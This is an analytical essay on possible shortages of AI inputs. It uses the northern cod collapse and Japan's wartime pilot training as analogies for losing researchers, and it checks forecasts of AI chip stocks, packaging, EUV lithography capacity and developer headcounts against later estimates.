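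Here S is the stock of fish, M is the largest stock the waters can support, a is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful, and C is the catch. The growth term has the same shape as Hubbert's later curve. The stock adds few fish when it is very small, because there are few parents, or very large, because food is short. Growth is greatest when the stock is half of M.

For a fishery with a maximum stock of 1,000 tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4, the yearly growth is:

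| Stock (tonnes) | Growth in a year, and so the catch that keeps the stock steady |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 800 | 64 |
| 500 | 100 |
| 200 | 64 |
| 100 | 36 |

Boats can take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely from a fish stock of 500 tonnes. If they take 400 tonnes in one year, the stock drops to 200 tonnes, and they can then take only 64 tonnes a year without reducing it further. The extra 300 tonnes came out of the breeding stock, so the sustainable catch stays lower until the fleet fishes less and lets the stock recover.

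Overfishing by a small amount does the same damage more slowly. If boats take 120 tonnes a year from the stock of 500 tonnes, they remove only 20 tonnes more than breeding replaces in the first year. But a smaller stock breeds less, so the gap widens. After ten years about half the stock, 241 tonnes, is left, and in the fourteenth year the boats can no longer find 120 tonnes to catch.

Schaefer also assumed that the catch is proportional to the stock and to fishing effort, C = q × E × S, where E is effort, such as the number of days at sea, and q measures how good the boats are at finding fish. The catch per day is then q × S, so scientists can use it to track the stock as long as q stays the same. If the stock halves while better sonar doubles q, boats catch as much per day as before and the stock looks healthy.

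### The collapse of northern cod

Something similar happened to the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, which people had fished for almost 500 years. In the 1950s and 1960s, large foreign trawlers arrived that could fish far offshore and freeze their catch on board. The catch of northern cod peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell steeply. In 1977 Canada extended its control over fishing to 200 miles from the coast, excluded most foreign boats and expected the stock to recover. Canadian companies bought their own trawlers.

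Government scientists judged the cod stock partly by the trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high. Crews had better equipment and more experience, and cod gather in dense groups, so boats could still fill their nets as the number of fish fell. Inshore fishermen with small boats and fixed traps complained through the 1980s that they were catching fewer and smaller cod. When scientists revised their estimates and advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, the government allowed 235,000 because it feared job losses.

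On 2 July 1992 Canada closed the fishery. The mass of breeding cod had fallen to perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of its level 30 years earlier, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water and a shortage of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, contributed to the collapse. Overfishing at least left the stock with little protection against a run of bad years. The government intended to close the fishery for two years but kept the ban on commercial fishing, with brief and limited exceptions, until June 2024. It then set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2 per cent of the 1968 catch.

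The obvious AI parallel is companies hiring professors away from universities, since professors train future researchers much as breeding cod produce future stock. The comparison is too pessimistic in most respects, because universities can refill posts and professors who leave can return. Studies of departing professors suggest some harm to their former students but nothing close to a collapse.

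The misleading catch rates are a more useful warning. A frontier developer that pays more than anyone else is like the best-equipped boat in the fleet. It can fill its vacancies quickly even when suitable people are becoming rare. Universities, start-ups and public laboratories, like the inshore fishermen, would notice a growing shortage first, because their posts would stay empty for longer and attract weaker candidates.

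### Japan's naval pilots

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, its navy had some of the best pilots in the world. Many had flown more than 600 hours. The navy had deliberately trained few pilots, to a very high standard. Saburō Sakai, later one of its best-known fighter pilots, recalled in his memoir that only 25 of the 70 recruits in his class graduated. This approach suited the short war Japan's leaders planned for.

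The fighting around the Solomon Islands did more harm to Japan's corps of naval pilots than the Battle of Midway in June 1942, where popular accounts often say Japan lost its best pilots in a single day. Parshall and Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that about 110 Japanese airmen died at Midway and that most of the carriers' aircrew survived. At the Battle of Santa Cruz in October 1942, the navy lost about 148 airmen. Land-based pilots were also flying more than 500 miles each way to fight over Guadalcanal, and those whose aircraft were damaged often failed to get home.

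Japan generally kept experienced pilots in combat until they died or became too ill or badly wounded to fly. Sakai began teaching only after a bullet blinded him in one eye, and in June 1944 the navy sent him back to fight over Iwo Jima. The schools had to expand quickly without enough good teachers, and they shortened their courses. Early in 1945 the navy stopped most pilot training and turned the training units into a combat force, the Tenth Air Fleet. Instructors and students flew suicide attacks off Okinawa, some in training aircraft. By then many new pilots had only about 100 hours of flying.

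The US Navy regularly brought experienced pilots home to teach. John Thach, who had devised a tactic that let slower American fighters survive against the Japanese Zero, went home after Midway to instruct new pilots and help make training films. This practice took skilled pilots away from the front when the navy could have used them there. But a pilot who teaches a tactic to hundreds of others helps a fleet more than he could by fighting, provided the war lasts long enough for them to finish training.

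The two navies' pilots met in large numbers at the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944. According to the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, the Japanese carrier groups had trained for two to six months, while the American pilots had at least two years' training and more than 300 flying hours. On the first day, Japan lost more than 200 carrier aircraft and the United States lost about 30.

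Training was only one reason for that result. American ships used radar to direct their fighters, American aircraft had become faster and tougher, and American submarines were sinking the tankers that carried Japan's fuel, which limited how much Japanese students could fly. The United States also had far more people and aircraft, so it could more easily send veterans home. Japan could not have matched the United States by rotating its pilots, but it would probably have lost its advantage in skill more slowly.

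These pilots are a good test of the teacher-hiring model, in which an immediate gain leads to a later loss, though nobody prominent seems to have compared them with AI researchers. The closest match in AI is the small group of people who have led large training runs, because every hour they spend teaching a newcomer delays the current project. A developer that believes the next year will decide the race has the same reason to keep them all on current projects that Japan's navy had to keep its pilots at the front. Scotty Wristen faced a smaller version of this choice in Abilene when new apprentices' mistakes slowed his electrical firm.

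The comparison has clear limits. Unlike Japan, a company can change its mind a year later and still have its experts, because researchers who stop teaching remain alive and in the field.

### When a historical comparison holds

The cases differ in what could replace the input, how long that took and whether heavy use damaged the source of new supply.

| Case | What could replace it | Delay | Did heavy use damage renewal? | Nearest counterpart in AI |
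|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal | Oil, gas, nuclear power, renewables | Decades | It had no renewal | Compute, for the effect of efficiency |
| US oil | Oil from shale | 38 years of lower output | It had no renewal | Human-written text |
| Chilean nitrate | Synthetic ammonia | 10 years to a patent, longer to spread | It had no renewal | Researchers, with AI agents as the substitute |
| Northern cod | New cod | More than 30 years | Yes | University teachers |
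| Naval pilots | Newly trained pilots | Up to two years or more | Yes, when instructors went to fight | People who have led large training runs |

Whether a resource was finite was a poor guide to whether it would run short. Coal, oil and metals are finite, but people found more of them or switched to something else. Northern cod could have fed people indefinitely, but the fishery collapsed within 25 years of its largest catch. A finite stock sets a limit, but price, technology and demand usually determine the outcome long before anyone reaches it.

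Substitutes explain most of the failed predictions. Jevons, Hubbert and Crookes all measured growth carefully, but Jevons assumed the fuel would stay the same, Hubbert the drilling method and Crookes the amount of farmland, and all three later changed. Predictions that AI will run short of researchers could make the same mistake if they leave out AI agents. Those who expect a substitute can also go wrong by assuming it will arrive in time; shale, for example, came too late to help American refineries in 1985.

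A long delay does most harm to users who cannot cut back while they wait. Households and factories could burn less coal when it became expensive, but a navy at war could not fly fewer missions for two years while students trained. Frontier developers are somewhere in between, because they can postpone a training run but fear that a rival will not postpone its own.

The most serious cases occurred when use damaged the source of renewal. Chips have little in common with cod or pilots in this respect, and the memory industry's record of shortages and gluts is a better guide to the future chip supply than the history of any mine or fishery. Researchers and skilled operators are more exposed because they also train their successors. Their situation would closely resemble that of cod or pilots if employers hired teachers faster than universities and training centres could replace them, and then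 did little teaching themselves. Rapid hiring would look like success for several years before the number of newly trained people fell.

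## Forecasts compared with what happened

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following three years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

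Dean multiplied two annual growth rates. He expected the performance of a given area of chip to rise 1.35-fold a year, as it had in the past, and the total area of AI chips produced to rise 1.65-fold. The product is 2.23, which he rounded to 2.25. His key assumption was that packaging and HBM would limit how fast production grew. He thought capacity for both would roughly double each year, but lowered the estimate to 1.65-fold because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

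Strictly, the product is the growth in yearly production, which can differ from growth in the stock. The table compares Dean's totals, in millions of H100-equivalents, with later estimates based on Epoch AI's sales data. His figures for 2023 and 2024 were estimates of past totals rather than forecasts.

| End of year | Dean | Based on Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | about 6.7 |
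| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 50, if sales keep growing at the recent rate |
| 2027 | 100 | |

Dean added up production, so the right comparison for 2025 is the 20 million sold, not the 12 to 16 million running. He also left out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, which Epoch AI counts if a major designer sold them. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, these chips made up about 14 per cent of all compute sold by September 2024. Most chips sold since then are faster, so removing the weak ones would probably lower the 20 million by only about a million.

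Start dates matter more for the early years. Epoch AI's count begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for all other makers. The two sources give similar figures for Nvidia's sales in 2023, 1.2 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so most of the gap that year comes from other makers and older chips.

The forecast for the end of 2025 was within about 10 per cent of the later estimate, but partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from too large a stock and expected it to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled. If he had started from 6.7 million, 2.25-fold growth would have given 15 million, a quarter too few.

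His projection for OpenAI also started too high and grew too slowly. He put its compute at 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, which gives about 1.6 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million over that year.

By mid-2026 the world total was roughly 31 million, compared with about 27 million on Dean's path, so the forecast for the end of 2026 looks about a fifth too low. That is a good result for a forecast made 20 months ahead in a market growing this fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's assessment of its own scenario, also found compute growth mostly on pace. The largest training run was a possible exception, because the group estimated that no developer had trained a model with substantially more compute than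 GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

### Which component would run short

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that electricity, chips, data and communication delays would allow by 2030. It assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. Its middle estimate was that one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run that year, with a range of 20 to 400 million.

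Dean's 100 million chips are the whole world's stock, so the two forecasts are much further apart than they look. If one developer had a quarter of the world's chips and used 80 per cent of them for training, a run on 100 million would require a world stock of 500 million. If recent growth lasts, the stock would exceed that by 2030. But the top of the study's range is 20 times the bottom, so very different outcomes would fit its forecast.

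The part about factories is easier to check. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60 per cent a year through 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The midpoints imply growth of 87 per cent, which is near the top of the study's range and closer to Dean's doubling than to TSMC's plan.

The 2024 study and Dean both predicted that packaging and HBM, rather than processor wafers, would limit production, and in 2025 they did. The four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's packaging capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output.

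Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, but by 2026 TSMC could not make enough N3 wafers. Both forecasts had combined N3 capacity with that of the older N5 process, and the total was ample. Spare N5 capacity is little help once the main designers have all moved to N3. The 2024 study mentioned that AI chips might come to dominate TSMC's best production lines, but left that possibility out of its main forecast.

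### Lithography machines in 2030

In March 2026 Patel argued that the limit would move again, to ASML's EUV machines, by 2028 or 2029. By his estimate, filling one gigawatt of data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made on a 3-nanometre process such as N3, 6,000 on a 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so those wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.

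A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so in a year it makes

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

Making one gigawatt of AI chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Patel counted 250 to 300 machines already in use. He expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. If all of them worked on AI chips, they could make about 200 gigawatts of chips a year (700 / 3.5).

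The ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030 is high. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so reaching it would take growth of 78 per cent a year. The ceiling matters only if developers want that much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year, and Elon Musk of adding 100 a year in space. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together that would be more than 250 gigawatts a year, not counting the chips needed for phones.

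ASML has since announced a faster expansion, to perhaps 110 machines a year by 2028. If it stays at that level, there will be about 750 machines by the end of 2030. That raises the ceiling only to about 215 gigawatts, because ASML would have delivered most of those machines anyway.

The speed of the machines makes a bigger difference. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. Machines in working factories usually run below their rated speed, and many of those installed are older. But if the same 700 machines averaged 150 wafers an hour, they could supply 400 gigawatts. Patel said he ignored improvements in speed for simplicity, so his estimate of 200 gigawatts is probably too low.

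It is too early to judge the forecast. ASML warned in October that it would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, which suggests the shortage of machines may arrive somewhat sooner than Patel expected.

### Employees in the billions

Forecasts of how many people frontier developers will employ are much rarer. One extrapolation from 2025 took each company's past growth in headcount and continued it:

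| | Yearly growth | 2025 | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 | July 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0-fold | 7,400 | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million | 32 billion |
| Anthropic | 2.4-fold | 2,300 | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million | 600 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.4-fold | 6,700 | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 8 million |

The 2047 figures are impossible, since the world has just over 8 billion people, and the text presenting the extrapolation itself describes them as ridiculous. According to the same text, hiring would not reach a hard limit before 2033, because Walmart already employs about 2 million people.

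A shortage of researchers would come earlier. If researchers make up the same share of staff as they did of job openings in March 2026 (12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI), the two companies would need about 410,000 of them in 2033, nearly twice the number of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States today. Money might run out even sooner. At Anthropic's current cost of about $1.3 million per employee a year, 2.4 million staff would cost $3.1 trillion a year.

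The forecast for Anthropic has been close so far. Growth of 2.4-fold from 2,300 gives about 5,500 employees in September 2026, and the company had about 5,300. Here too, errors cancelled out, because Anthropic probably started with fewer employees than assumed, about 2,000 in September 2025, but then grew faster, by 2.7-fold.

For OpenAI, the same method gives about 18,000 employees at the end of 2026, more than twice the 8,000 the company reportedly planned. Most of the error comes from the starting figure, which market-research firms supplied. Lower counts from press reports implied 1.7-fold annual growth and only 7,400 employees in 2027, fewer than OpenAI reportedly planned for the end of 2026.

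### How small differences move a shortage by years

The date of a shortage, such as when two developers would absorb the world's chips, is harder to forecast than supply or demand alone because it depends on the gap between their growth rates. If supply starts 50 per cent above demand and demand triples every year, demand catches up with supply after ln(1.5) / ln(3/g) years, where g is the factor by which supply grows each year.

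| Yearly growth in supply | Years until demand catches up |
|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 1.4 |
| 2.6-fold | 2.8 |
| 2.8-fold | 5.9 |
| 3-fold | Never |

Dean forecast a growth rate of 2.25, but the world's total grew at a rate of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. Using Dean's rate instead of 2.6 halves the predicted time until this shortage. Raising the rate by 8 per cent, from 2.6 to 2.8, delays the shortage by another three years. Estimates of chip sales are rarely accurate to 8 per cent, so a forecast that names the year of a shortage several years ahead is usually too precise.

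Long forecasts of supply alone have the same problem to a lesser degree. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in The New York Times in August 2026 that chip capacity was doubling about every nine months and that Epoch AI projected about 200 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. Doubling every nine months from 20 million at the end of 2025 would give 320 million by then, while reaching 200 million takes growth of only about 2.15-fold a year. Dean's forecast, extended by a year, also comes to about 200 million, because he expected a wafer shortage to slow production growth after 2027.

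### What trends leave out

A forecast that only extends past production does not include prices, so it leaves out how people ease a shortage when something becomes expensive. In 2026, for instance, phone makers bought less memory and owners kept old H100s running. Hubbert's curve similarly left out shale oil. High prices also reduce demand, so Anthropic will stop doubling its staff long before it runs out of people to hire.

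Higher prices can also make spending a poor guide to supply. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Spending has therefore exceeded his forecast by much more than compute has. Some of the extra money is for later years. Patel says, for example, that Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Higher prices probably account for some of it too, since Dean had assumed that the cost of an H100-equivalent would fall by a fifth in 2026.

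### What experts missed

People who know an industry well can take prices into account, but they tend to expect unusual growth to fade. In 2024 TSMC forecast that demand for AI servers would grow by 50 per cent a year for five years. Spending on AI chips has grown by about 70 per cent a year. The two measures are not quite the same, but after two years a factory built for 50 per cent annual growth would have 22 per cent less capacity than 70 per cent growth requires.

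Customer demand for AI was even more surprising. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts some sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The rate had already more than quadrupled in 2025, and companies of that size almost never keep growing so fast, so a slowdown was the natural forecast. AI Futures Project notes that forecasters in an earlier survey had predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025.

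Spending forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on track with an earlier projection, and that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

According to Patel, even Google underestimated its own need for chips. In 2025 Anthropic arranged to buy about a million TPUs before Google's managers saw how quickly demand for Google's own models would rise. When Google then asked TSMC for more chips, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data and calls it his own narrative, so the details may be wrong.

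Doubt about demand grows along the supply chain. According to Patel, developers know what they need, Nvidia builds a little less, and some suppliers further back build only half. If each of three companies in a row builds 10 per cent less than its customer orders, the last one builds 73 per cent of what the developer wanted. The industry's history of gluts gives each company a sensible reason to build less.

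Chip supply over the next year or two is easier to predict than demand, because companies announce new plants years before they open, while a better coding agent can raise demand within months.
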